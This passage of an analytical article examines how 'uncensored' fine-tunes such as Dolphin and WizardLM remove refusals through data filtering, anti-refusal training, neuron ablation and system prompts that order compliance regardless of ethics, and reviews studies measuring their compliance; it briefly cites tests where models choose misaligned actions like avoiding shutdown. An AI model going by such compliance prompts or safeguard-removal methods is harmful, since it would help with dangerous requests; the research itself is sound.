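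X1 8B followed in October 2025. The Dolphin team describes it as an effort to "directly uncensor" Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while keeping or improving its abilities. That goal probably explains why the team switched from a base model to an instruct model. Companies such as Meta put far more work into their instruct models than a hobbyist can put into a fine-tune, and anyone who starts from the base model has to teach it the same skills again.

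Both models also keep the original developer's chat template, the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the answers. Hartford had used a different template, ChatML, for the Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo versions, which started from base models. Keeping the original template presumably helps preserve the instruct model's skills, but it also means that requests arrive in the format in which the model learned to refuse.

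For X1 405B, the Dolphin team started from Tülu 3, which they preferred to Meta's instruct model in conversation. They trained it on examples of compliance with requests that models normally refuse, which Hartford had once declined to do. They first tried this approach on a 70-billion-parameter Tülu. Mixing in ordinary instruction data made the model less compliant than training on the compliance examples alone.

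This is compatible with the finding by Qi and colleagues that ordinary data makes instruct models more compliant. They compared ordinary fine-tuning to no fine-tuning, while the Dolphin team compared a data mixture to anti-refusal data alone. Ordinary data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but much less effectively than examples that contradict it.

Even after training on those examples in the first stage, the 405-billion-parameter model answered only about 60% of harmful requests. This is the best available indication of how persistent an instruct model's refusals can be, since filtered data would have done less to remove them than these examples did. But the result comes from one model and the team's own test, and a longer first stage might have reduced refusals further.

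The team then added a second stage with a method called KTO, which learns from answers labeled as desirable or undesirable. Hartford's filter discarded refusals, but KTO can use them as examples of what to avoid, which trains the model directly against refusing. Starting from an instruct model doesn't guarantee that its skills survive. The 70-billion-parameter trial version was one of the team's most uncensored models but scored about 20% lower on benchmarks than the Tülu model it came from, so the team included more ordinary data in this stage for the larger model.

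Hugging Face's *Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano*, a copy of the makers' model card, describes the model as their first trained entirely by reinforcement learning. Instead of imitating sample answers, the model writes its own, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Most of the training requests were harmful, the kind that Hartford's filter would have removed along with their refusals.

The Dolphin team argues that this was necessary because models learn the idea of a harmless assistant in pretraining, the initial training on web text. In their view, later training strengthens that idea, and fine-tuning on compliant answers can't reliably overcome it. If they are right, even a base model would show some of the caution it associates with the assistant role once it is trained to act as an assistant.

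Their experience doesn't establish this, because Trinity Nano already followed instructions when they began. Its refusals could have come from pretraining, from later training by its developer, Arcee AI, or from both. To tell these apart, someone would have to fine-tune Arcee's base model on filtered data and count how often it refused.

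## Why do these models still refuse, and what does the system prompt do?

To support the complaint about Dolphin 2.2.1, unalignedman pasted the model's reply to the drug question into the discussion. The reply warned against trying because it is illegal and dangerous, and recommended professional help for anyone struggling with addiction. This is a residual refusal, meaning one that remains after a model's makers tried to remove refusals.

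Hartford said that he was training the model to be neither censored nor uncensored, and that he could not undo the base model's own biases and beliefs.

If he is right, residual refusals are to be expected, because his data contains little to contradict a tendency to refuse that the model already has. As a rough picture, let $p$ be the probability that a model refuses a request $x$ under a system prompt $s$, and write the odds of refusal as a product:

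$$\frac{p}{1-p} = B(x) \cdot F(x) \cdot S(s)$$

$B$ is the odds that the base model would refuse in the role of an assistant. $F$ is the factor by which fine-tuning changes those odds, and $S$ is the factor by which the system prompt changes them. Real effects won't multiply this neatly. Training on ordinary helpful answers probably makes $F$ smaller than 1, and anti-refusal training can make it much smaller. Hartford didn't aim his filter or his training data at $B$.

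### Refusals and caution left in the data

Some of the remaining refusals may come from examples the filter missed. The answer unalignedman pasted has no apology, no "I cannot" and no mention of being an AI, so a similar answer from ChatGPT could have passed a phrase filter. Kim and Kim found that models can learn to refuse from answers that give only the reasons for refusing.

One answer isn't enough to identify its source, though, and a base model can produce similar text. To measure the effect of missed refusals, someone could filter the same data twice, once with a phrase list and once with a good judge model, then train the same base model on each version. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

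Dolphin may also have picked up caution from ChatGPT answers that did what the user asked. Such answers often include safety reminders or advice to see a professional, and a filter that looks for refusals will leave many of them in. In *Dolphin 2.6 Phi-2*, Hartford and Fernandes print a sample conversation with a small Dolphin built on Microsoft's Phi-2. The makers had filtered the data to remove "alignment and bias". The user asks for a plan to train an army of dolphins to provide transport, protection and fish, and doesn't mention ethics. The model gives a plan, but it recommends dolphins born in captivity "for ethical reasons" and suggests consulting a marine biologist or a vet about the dolphins' diet.

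A habit of adding warnings to ordinary answers could lead a model to refuse harmful requests. If an answer about making drugs opens with a legal warning, advice against making them is a more natural continuation than a list of ingredients. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The effect was probably limited in Bianchi and colleagues' data, since their LLaMA gave unsafe answers to most malicious requests after training on ordinary instruction pairs alone.

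For version 2.2, Hartford also added part of Samantha, a set of conversations with a companion persona, and he writes that Dolphin can now give personal advice and "will care about your feelings". The suggestion of addiction support in the pasted refusal fits that description. But unalignedman's complaint seems to cover earlier Mistral versions too, which did not have the Samantha data.

### What the base model contributes

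unalignedman had a good objection to Hartford's explanation. The raw Mistral model would complete anything, so how could it be the source of the refusals? The answer probably lies in how people prompt it. If the prompt is the first line of an instruction manual, the likeliest continuation is more of the manual. If the prompt is a harmful request from a user, followed by a label for the assistant's reply, the model has to predict what an assistant would write, and assistants often decline such requests.

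In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether three base models refuse harmful requests: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B. They gave the models 100 harmful requests in a chat format and counted answers that opened with common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The count probably missed some refusals that were worded differently.

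Qwen and Gemma may well have learned to refuse from the many ChatGPT transcripts now on the web. Readers of the post pointed out that developers had also added synthetic text to Qwen's training data and filtered unsafe text out of Gemma's. Meta collected LLaMA's web data before ChatGPT's release, yet LLaMA still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna, its chat descendant, gave long moral explanations. When the researchers strengthened LLaMA's own refusal direction, it often claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. One of the researchers guessed that people write "Sorry, I can't help with that" very often online, mostly because they don't know the answer.

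*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often untuned models refused harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model for Dolphin 2.2.1, refused 16% of them. Llama 3 8B, the base model for Dolphin 2.9, refused 48%, and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 35%.

In the formula above, Llama's rate corresponds to odds of about 0.92 and Mistral's to about 0.19. If fine-tuning on filtered data divided both odds by five, a number chosen only for illustration, the fine-tuned Llama would refuse about 16% of the requests and the fine-tuned Mistral about 4%. Two Dolphins trained on identical data could therefore refuse at very different rates because they started from different models.

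To find what produces these refusals, Yu and colleagues also searched for a small set of neurons that would refuse on its own, while the rest of the network would comply. In each model, they found such a set containing less than 1% of the candidate neurons. Switching it off reduced refusals on BeaverTails to zero. On another set of harmful requests, switching it off raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 42% to 88%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. The search had rewarded harmful answers from the remaining neurons, so some of the increase may come from selecting a more compliant network rather than from removing refusals. Still, Yu and colleagues did not change any weights, so whatever produced the refusals was already in the base models.

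Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, report similar behavior in Olmo 3 7B, a base model with public training data. They tested it on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound similar. Olmo refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones when prompted in a plain user-and-assistant format. It refused a question about mass violence in all eight attempts, and the printed reply was a polite apology like a commercial chatbot's. It always answered a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

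So this base model had already learned to distinguish the two kinds of request fairly well. The researchers also collected 1,800 documents from its training sources that contain paragraphs opening with typical chatbot refusals. They did this to compare the model's internal states, so the number does not measure how common such text is or how much of the behavior it caused.

A classifier labeled 62% of Olmo's non-refusals to unsafe requests as harmful. The rest included harmless replies, and some answers labeled harmful only repeated the request. A base model can fail to help for many reasons, and fine-tuning on good answers may fix the incoherent replies without affecting the refusals.

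Hartford had earlier made a similar point in Cognitive Computations' model card for *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, where he wrote that LLaMA "has inherent ethical beliefs" and that no model is therefore truly uncensored. The experiments support the practical point that these models still refuse some requests. It is less clear that "beliefs" is the right word, since a model that predicts how an assistant would reply will refuse some requests whether or not it has any ethical views.

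### Do these tendencies survive fine-tuning?

A tendency in the base model matters for Dolphin only if it lasts through training on millions of helpful answers. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on this, though its aim was to make models safer. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction training, including examples of refusals, after which the models nearly always refused harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

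| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The full method lowered the rate of harmful answers to 8.4%. It also marked harmful passages during pretraining with a special tag, which the model could use to steer its answers. The added refusal dialogues and moral lessons are more relevant to Dolphin, because ordinary web text contains both. They cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.6% to 20.0%, and that difference remained after fine-tuning on harmless data.

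The experiment differs from Dolphin's training in several ways. Maini and colleagues gave every model safety examples before the math problems, so the pretraining text may have worked by making the safety training more durable. They also deliberately added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining text, probably in larger amounts than a model would get from ordinary web text. Hartford's fine-tuning taught the model to be an assistant, which probably changes how it handles requests more than training on math problems does. The results make it plausible that some of a base model's refusals survive in Dolphin, but they don't show how many.

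The second row of the table is also relevant to the suggestion that Gemma's base model refuses because its developer removed unsafe text. In these small models, training only on the safest text made harmful answers slightly more common after fine-tuning. The researchers think a model that never sees unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Removing examples of one behavior does not reliably teach the opposite behavior. Similarly, Hartford's filter removed refusals from the training data, but models trained on that data can still refuse.

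Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that the effects of pretraining data lasted through much heavier training. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of them on data that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then tested the models on scenarios offering two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before further training, the standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. Both models were then trained on the same set of more than two million conversations, followed by preference training. Afterward, the rates were 34% and 9% under a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

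These scenarios measure choices between actions, so the percentages don't directly measure refusals. A model whose added documents showed AI systems behaving badly started out worse than the standard model, at 51%, but ended up better than it after the same later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. The base model clearly matters for Dolphin, but this result means that one can't infer the fine-tuned model's refusal rate from the base model's.

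### When a model complies but doesn't know the answer

A model can also fail to help because it lacks the knowledge. Hartford's approach assumes that the base model already has the information, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes base models that lack some of it. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about topics related to biological weapons. Their filter searched for about 6,000 specialized terms. In some versions, a classifier then reviewed the documents that contained at least two of them.

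The best filtered models scored close to chance on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, while their general knowledge barely changed. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, they scored below the unfiltered model. But they did much better when the prompt included a summary of the paper a question was based on.

Fine-tuning a model that lacks the facts needed to answer dangerous biology questions on Dolphin's data could produce an assistant that tries to answer every biology question but gets the dangerous ones wrong. Neither a system prompt nor ablation would supply the missing facts. A tester who counts only refusals would call this model fully compliant, while one who counts only correct answers might conclude that it was subtly refusing. LLaMA's claims of inability make refusal and ignorance even harder to tell apart, because "I don't know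 how" can be either a refusal or the truth.

Removing dangerous knowledge is harder when the model can work it out from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in an artificial world of drugs and health effects. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed effect-to-drug statements from the pretraining text and trained the model to refuse requests for them. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still gave harmful answers 43% of the time, because it could reverse the safe statements.

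Removing every mention of unsafe effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. EleutherAI's filtering had caused a much smaller loss, perhaps because specialized biology is easier to separate from other knowledge than side effects are from medicine. Most of Dolphin's base models had no comparable documented filtering, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the drug refusal. The answer unalignedman received also shows no sign of confusion about the subject.

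### How a model learns to follow its system prompt

Hartford told unalignedman that getting results would take "creative prompt engineering", and that the system prompt gives a lot of influence over the model. That influence comes partly from Dolphin's training data. Like Microsoft's Orca, Dolphin learned from examples that combine a system prompt, a request and an answer that suits both. The system prompt might be an instruction to explain in detail, or to use language that a small child could follow. To predict the answer well, the model has to take the system prompt into account.

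Information theory gives a measure of how much there is to learn from this. Let $S$, $X$ and $Y$ now stand for the system prompt, request and answer of a random training example, and let $H$ be the average uncertainty about the answer. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by using the system prompt is

$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, S) = I(Y; S \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the system prompt adds about the answer once the request is known. If every example had the same system prompt, this would be zero, and training would not teach the model to use the prompt. When the prompts vary and the answers match them, it is positive, and the model learns to play the role that the prompt describes.

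A prompt that orders the model to ignore ethics goes beyond these examples, because the filtered data can't contain many cases in which such an order leads to a harmful answer. If the prompt works, the model must be generalizing from other roles to one it has hardly seen. This is less reliable than behavior the model was trained on directly, which may be why the same model can follow a harmless instruction perfectly and still refuse some requests.

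System prompts also affect models that have had no instruction training. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues reported testing Pythia 12B, a base model trained on text from before ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. With Vicuna's system prompt added, it refused all of them, often by claiming that it was unable to help. Vicuna's prompt describes a conversation with an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it contains no rules about safety.

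This is an informal result from one weak model, and the change in format may have contributed to it. But it suggests that a friendly, neutral prompt can increase refusals by making the text look more like a conversation with a typical AI assistant. Another commenter expected a base model to give a "henchman" far fewer scruples than an "assistant". A compliance prompt for Dolphin may work similarly, by describing a character who would not refuse.

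### What Dolphin's makers recommend

Hartford's advice about the system prompt changed between versions. From version 2.2 on, the standard format included a line introducing the model as Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant. For versions 2.5 and 2.6, he told users that this line might not be enough. In the model card *Dolphin 2.6 Mistral 7b*, he calls the model "very obedient" but says users may still need to encourage it because he had not used DPO.

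Hartford's example of encouragement is a long prompt that orders the model to comply regardless of ethics or law. It promises a reward for obedience and describes an absurd, cruel consequence for each refusal. The request that follows is a harmless one about an army of dolphins, so the example doesn't show whether the prompt works on harmful requests. Hartford also repeats his usual warning that the model will comply even with unethical requests. This is consistent with the model needing encouragement if he meant the model with a suitable prompt, but a reader who sees only the warning would expect it to comply by default.

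The card for the Phi-2 version has the same warning without the advice about encouragement. Its sample system prompt tells the model it is an expert in dolphin training and doesn't mention ethics. Phi-2 may have needed less encouragement, or the makers may have just chosen a different example, but they published no comparison.

By Dolphin 3.0, the system prompt had become a selling point. Hartford and colleagues write that companies such as OpenAI impose a single form of alignment on everyone, whereas Dolphin lets the system's owner set the prompt and decide the alignment. They also warn that without a system prompt, the model will default to behavior the owner might not want. In their example, the prompt adds a restriction by telling the model to write code only in Go, and the user then asks for Python.

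An owner has only partial control over what the model refuses. The owner can choose the wording of the system prompt, but the model's weights determine how much effect it has. If the base model and fine-tuning leave a strong tendency to refuse some request, the prompt may not overcome it. The same limit applies to an owner who wants more caution, since a prompt that forbids medical advice works only to the extent that the model follows it. Hartford seems to recognize this in his older advice to add a separate alignment layer.

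The Venice Edition's card repeats the text about the owner's control and adds a prompt that the Dolphin team used to make the model "as uncensored as possible". This prompt is much shorter than the one for 2.6 and contains no rewards or threats. It describes the model as uncensored and says that it follows instructions regardless of ethical or legal concerns. For X1 Trinity Nano, which learned to answer harmful requests through reinforcement learning, the suggested prompt is a single sentence that calls the assistant helpful, unbiased and uncensored. The prompts may have become shorter because training had removed more of the refusals, but a change in the developers' preferences could also explain it.

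Researchers rely on these prompts too. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that monitor language models, used the Venice Edition to write harmful test prompts. The researchers copied the compliance prompt verbatim from the model's card and also told the model in the task instructions not to include refusals. They evidently did not want to depend on its default behavior, even though its makers had combined fine-tuning with ablation.

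### Why a test needs to report the system prompt

No published test seems to compare a Dolphin model's responses to the same harmful requests with and without a system prompt. The prompt's effect could be large, as it was for Pythia, or small in a model that already answers nearly everything.

Without that comparison, a refusal rate is hard to interpret. With the invented factor of five, a model that refuses 16% of requests by default would get the same score as one that refuses 48% by default but is tested under a prompt that divides its odds of refusing by five. The first has lost most of its tendency to refuse, while the second needs the prompt to suppress it. *Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition-heretic-2* (2025), a listing by a hosting company, reports 10 refusals in 100 requests for the Venice Edition. The meaning of that figure depends on whether the tester used the makers' compliance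 prompt.

"No system prompt" can also be ambiguous. Some software inserts a default prompt when the user leaves the field empty, so two testers could both report using the default settings even though they gave the model different text. Dolphin's standard line about a helpful AI assistant is also not neutral if it has an effect like Vicuna's.

A useful test would run the same requests with an empty system prompt, the standard line and the makers' compliance prompt, and publish the exact text of each. It should also try the compliance prompt on an ordinary instruct model built from the same base model. If that model's refusals fell just as far, much of the effect that people attribute to the filtered data would be due to the prompt. The test should also measure answer quality. In the discussion of the post by Kissane and colleagues, a commenter who evaluates models for dangerous capabilities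 said, citing only personal experience, that getting past a refusal with a clever prompt usually produces a weaker answer than fine-tuning does. If this is true of Dolphin, the system prompt could remove a refusal without producing the best answer the model can give.

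## How compliant are these models when tested?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of safety examples on a model is to train the same base model with and without them. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, using Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset. The dataset contains conversations in which people compared two answers from a model. For the helpful part, about 73% of the total, they asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the worse of the two, so the other counted as preferred.

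The researchers trained three base models on only the helpful part of the dataset, then trained fresh copies on the full dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied DPO. They tested the models on XSTest, sampling 25 answers for each request, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases.

| Base model | Unsafe requests refused: helpful part only | Unsafe requests refused: full dataset | Safe requests refused: helpful part only | Safe requests refused: full dataset |
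|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

After training on only the helpful part of the data, the models refused almost nothing. Leaving out the harmless part changes the data in much the same way as refusal filtering, because it removes the sensitive requests along with their answers. But this split doesn't depend on searching for refusal phrases, because people had separate instructions for the two parts.

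The harmless part of the dataset contains few good refusals. When Chehbouni and colleagues annotated a sample of its preferred answers, about 12% declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44% were failures, such as nonsense or claims not to understand. The remaining 44% were harmful answers that people had preferred only because the alternative was worse. The models still learned to refuse, often by apologizing for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone.

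The researchers also trained a version of each model after deleting every conversation whose prompt mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as *Muslim* or *young*, to test whether the dataset taught models to associate these groups with harm. The results also give an idea of what happens when a filter misses some refusals. GPT-2's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 61% to 49%, Pythia's from 44% to 39% and OPT's from 63% to 59%, so the conversations left in the harmless part of the dataset were enough to teach most of the refusal behavior.

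These comparisons probably make filtering look more effective than it would be with a newer base model. Chehbouni and colleagues chose old models so that any safety behavior would come from the dataset. Llama 3 8B, the base model for Dolphin 2.9, refused 48% of harmful requests in Yu and colleagues' test before any fine-tuning, and helpful examples would have to overcome that tendency to refuse. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean the answers were useful. GPT-2 Large is a weak model from 2019, and the researchers cut its answers off at 50 tokens. The LLaMA that Bianchi and colleagues trained without safety examples is a better guide to harmful compliance, since people read its answers and judged 44 of 50 unsafe.

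### Tests of published models

Tests of models on Hugging Face cover newer and larger models but control much less for differences between them. Lin and colleagues randomly sampled 12 uncensored models for each of four production methods and tested them alongside the models they came from. They used 55 requests, five from each of the 11 categories in CatQA, a public set of harmful questions. An answer counted as compliant if it contained none of the 227 phrases they had collected from filter scripts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5.

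| Production method | Compliance of starting models | Compliance of uncensored models | GPT-4o harm score, starting models | GPT-4o harm score, uncensored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 20.6% | 77.6% | 1.71 | 4.43 |
| Ablation | 12.5% | 68.0% | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% | 3.83 | 4.03 |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% | 4.47 | 4.39 |

The models in the last two rows mostly inherited their compliance from the already uncensored models they were built from. Compression is only meant to make a model smaller, so the drop of almost four points in the compression row gives a rough idea of how much these averages can change for reasons unrelated to uncensoring.

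Trained models complied more often than ablated ones, but the models they started from also complied more often. Training raised compliance by 57 percentage points and ablation by 55.5. Training divided the average odds of refusing by about 13, and ablation divided them by about 15. This table therefore doesn't show that training removes more refusals.

The training row's 77.6% average combines models trained on filtered data with models trained on harmful answers, so it can't be read as the compliance rate of filtered fine-tunes. Filtered fine-tunes were only about 29% of the models whose data Lin and colleagues could trace, so a sample of 12 with the same proportions would contain three or four of them. If it contained three, the average would be about the same whether those three complied with 40% of requests and the other nine with 90%, or the three complied with 85% and the other nine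 with 75%.

Another reason for caution is that the training row may mostly reflect attempts to undo safety training rather than Hartford's original recipe of teaching a base model to chat without refusals. The row's starting models complied with only 20.6% of the requests on average, whereas the three base models that Yu and colleagues tested refused between 16% and 48%. The requests and scoring differed, but a gap this large suggests that many of the starting models were instruct models with safety training.

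*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports compliance rates for individual models, including two made by methods close to refusal filtering. It tested 20 modified models and, for comparison, five ordinary instruct models, most with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The selection favored large, recent models from different families, so it isn't a random sample of what people download. The study used new test requests to reduce the chance that a model had already seen them in its uncensoring data, a precaution that matters more for models trained on harmful answers than for those fine-tuned on filtered data.

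In the September 2025 preprint, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary ones. The two WizardLM-Uncensored models complied somewhat more often than average, with 84% for the 33-billion-parameter version and 82% for a version based on Falcon 40B. A copy of the 33B model's original card on Hugging Face, *WizardLM-33B-V1.0-Uncensored*, lists one of Hartford's "unfiltered" WizardLM datasets. Hartford warns on the card for an earlier model of about the same size, *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, that an uncensored model "has no guardrails", but the 33B model still failed to comply with about one request in six.

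Nine other models in the sample have names that indicate ablation and no further treatment. Their average compliance rate was 67%, close to the 68% that Lin and colleagues found for ablated models, but individual rates ranged from 35% to 84%. The WizardLM models complied about as often as the most compliant of the nine. They also had less safety training to overcome, because their makers trained them from 2023 base models, while most of the ablated models came from recent instruct models with strong safety training.

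Some models were tested both with and without modification, and comparing those versions is more informative than the averages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct complied with 12% of the requests, an ablated version with 82%, and an ablated version with additional fine-tuning with 96%. Ablation raised the compliance of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen from 4% to 67%. Sokhansanj did not test the original WizardLM with its refusals intact, so the same comparison is not possible for that model. The two versions of the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM would suit such a test, since they differ mainly in the deleted examples.

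The rates also depend on which requests are tested. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (October 2025) describes a set of 50 requests, but its appendix lists 49, and the preprint's percentages fit 49. By my count of the regional labels in the appendix, 23 of the 49 concern Chinese regulations.

Some of the requests about Chinese rules are for political speech that would be legal in most other countries, such as praise for Taiwan's sovereignty. Modified models from Western families, including WizardLM, complied with these requests more often than with those about European rules. Their compliance rates might be lower on a set with fewer political requests. With one answer to each of 49 requests, the 84% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points.

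Both studies found that compliance varies by subject. In Lin and colleagues' test, uncensored models complied with 89% of requests about malware, 53% of those for hateful or violent content, and 40% of those for adult content. Sokhansanj found the smallest increases in compliance on requests for biased or discriminatory text, and suggests that people who uncensor models don't prioritize them. For filtered fine-tunes, the base model may also refuse more on some subjects than on others. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations, and part of the variation in Lin and colleagues' results may come from how responses were scored.

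### How scoring changes the result

To calculate a compliance rate, someone has to sort answers from refusals, and both kinds of mistake affect the result. Let $p$ be the true compliance rate, $a$ the share of compliant answers that the scoring recognizes, and $b$ the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = p \cdot a + (1-p) \cdot b$$

Scoring with a phrase list probably misses a larger share of refusals ($b$) from filtered fine-tunes than from other models. Lin and colleagues' phrases came from filter scripts, so filtered training data contains few refusals with those phrases. When a model trained on that data does refuse, it is more likely to use other words, as in the reply that unalignedman received. Suppose two models each comply with 60% of requests, and the scoring recognizes 95% of their compliant answers. If it misses 10% of one model's refusals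 and 50% of the other's, the measured compliance rates are 61% and 77%.

Ablated models may have the opposite problem. They keep much of the original model's style, so they can open with an apology or an ethical warning and then do what the user asked. A phrase list would count that as a refusal, which lowers $a$. Together, the two errors would make filtered fine-tunes look more compliant than ablated models even if both complied equally often.

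The harm scores allow a partial check for hidden refusals. If a refusal scores 1, an average of 4.43 means that at most 14% of answers were refusals, even if every other answer scored 5. Hidden refusals therefore can't explain most of the compliance in the training row, but they could still be common in the filtered fine-tunes. If the sample included three of these models and they produced all the answers that scored 1, more than half of their answers could have scored 1.

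The scores also suggest that the list flagged many answers that weren't refusals. Konstanta-7B, a merged model, gave 55 answers, of which 23 counted as refusals because they contained a listed phrase. GPT-4o gave the model's answers an average harm score of 4.65. If that average covers all 55, at most four can have scored 1, so GPT-4o rated at least 19 of the supposed refusals as harmful to some degree. For hateful and violent content, the uncensored models' average score was 4.47, almost as high as for malware, although their compliance rate was 36 points lower. Many of the hateful answers may have counted as refusals only because they contained a listed phrase.

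This reasoning assumes that Lin and colleagues averaged the scores of all answers, as their description suggests. If they left out answers containing listed phrases, the starting models' figures are the odd ones instead, because the answers counted as compliant would average only 1.5 to 1.7 in the first two rows of the table. Most of those answers must have been nearly harmless, and many were probably refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Either way, the phrase list misclassified a good number of answers, and the true gap between these uncensored models and their starting models is probably wider than reported.

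The evidence that trained models comply more than ablated ones is much weaker. GPT-4o gave the two groups nearly the same harm scores, and Llama gave both an average of 4.40. The ten-point difference in compliance could come from the phrase list or from chance. Compliance rates for the modified models in Sokhansanj's preprint had a standard deviation of 16 points, so two random samples of 12 models would typically differ by several points even if the methods worked equally well.

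AI judges don't depend on particular phrases, but they make mistakes of their own. Sokhansanj had a judge separate several kinds of refusal from partial and full compliance. In one kind of refusal, the model quietly completes a safer request in place of the original, which a phrase list would usually count as compliance. Partial compliance covers answers that technically do what the user asked but are too vague to help much. The headline rates include these partial answers, which makes a considerable difference for WizardLM. The 33B model complied fully with 69% of the requests and the Falcon version with 76%.

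For the journal version, Sokhansanj labeled 300 answers by hand and compared five judges with these labels. On the simple question of whether an answer complied, agreement was as follows:

| Judge | Agreement with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, used for the preprint | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97.3% |
| GPT-5, used for the journal version | 99.7% |

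Llama 3.3 70B was almost always correct as a judge in Kim and Kim's study but performed poorly in another. The two studies gave it different instructions and different answers to judge. Uncensored models may also be harder to judge than ordinary ones, since they produce more answers that partly comply or add a warning.

GPT-5 matched the human labels in 99.3% of cases even when it had to choose among all six categories. That score deserves some suspicion, because two people would rarely agree that often on categories with such unclear boundaries. All the human labels came from one person, and labels from a second person would show how much of the agreement reflects the first person's reading of the categories.

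Switching the judge to GPT-5 raised the average for modified models from 74.1% to 80.0% and the average for ordinary models from 18.8% to 19.2%. The models and the test were the same, so the change of judge probably accounts for most of the six-point increase. The families with models near the top also changed, from Qwen, Wizard and Mistral in the preprint to Qwen, GLM and Mistral in the journal version. The preprint's 84% and 82% for the WizardLM models are therefore provisional. Sokhansanj (2026) also published a two-page correction to the article in January 2026, but Drexel University's catalog entry for the correction does not include which results it affects.

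### What about Dolphin?

None of these results gives a compliance rate for Dolphin. Sokhansanj's sample includes no Dolphin model, and Lin and colleagues report their comparison of methods as averages. The figures from Dolphin's makers and hosts are for later versions, such as the Venice Edition and X1 405B, which started from instruct models, so they don't show what filtering alone achieves.

Hobbyists have their own benchmark, the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard on Hugging Face. Olga's *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer* describes two scores, one for what a model knows about sensitive subjects and one for its willingness to discuss them. Separate scores help to distinguish refusal from ignorance. The questions are secret, which stops model makers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking what counts as willingness. A model that talks freely about controversial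 subjects may still refuse to help with a crime, so the willingness score isn't a substitute for a compliance rate.

A reasonable guess is that the first Dolphin complies with 80% to 90% of direct harmful requests. Its makers started from the original LLaMA, as Bianchi and colleagues did, and used the same kind of filter on its data as was used for WizardLM-Uncensored. In Kissane and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA refused about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. If the 33B WizardLM started from a similar rate and ended at 16%, fine-tuning divided its odds of refusing by about five. This factor is only a rough estimate because the model sizes, requests and scoring methods differed. It also can't be assumed to apply to Dolphins built on Llama 3 or Mistral, whose makers used different data and whose users often add a system prompt that the tests above did not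 include.

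## Who uses these models, and should they be published?

Nobody knows how many people use uncensored models. Many of the models run on people's own computers, where neither the makers nor the websites that host the files can see what anyone asks, so researchers have to count downloads, copies and the software that people build on the models instead.

Sokhansanj found 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face in September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. By comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million alone. Downloads overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a newly rented server each day may download it each time. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that nobody had uncensored. The download total leaves out about a tenth of the models, for which figures were missing.

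### How the models spread

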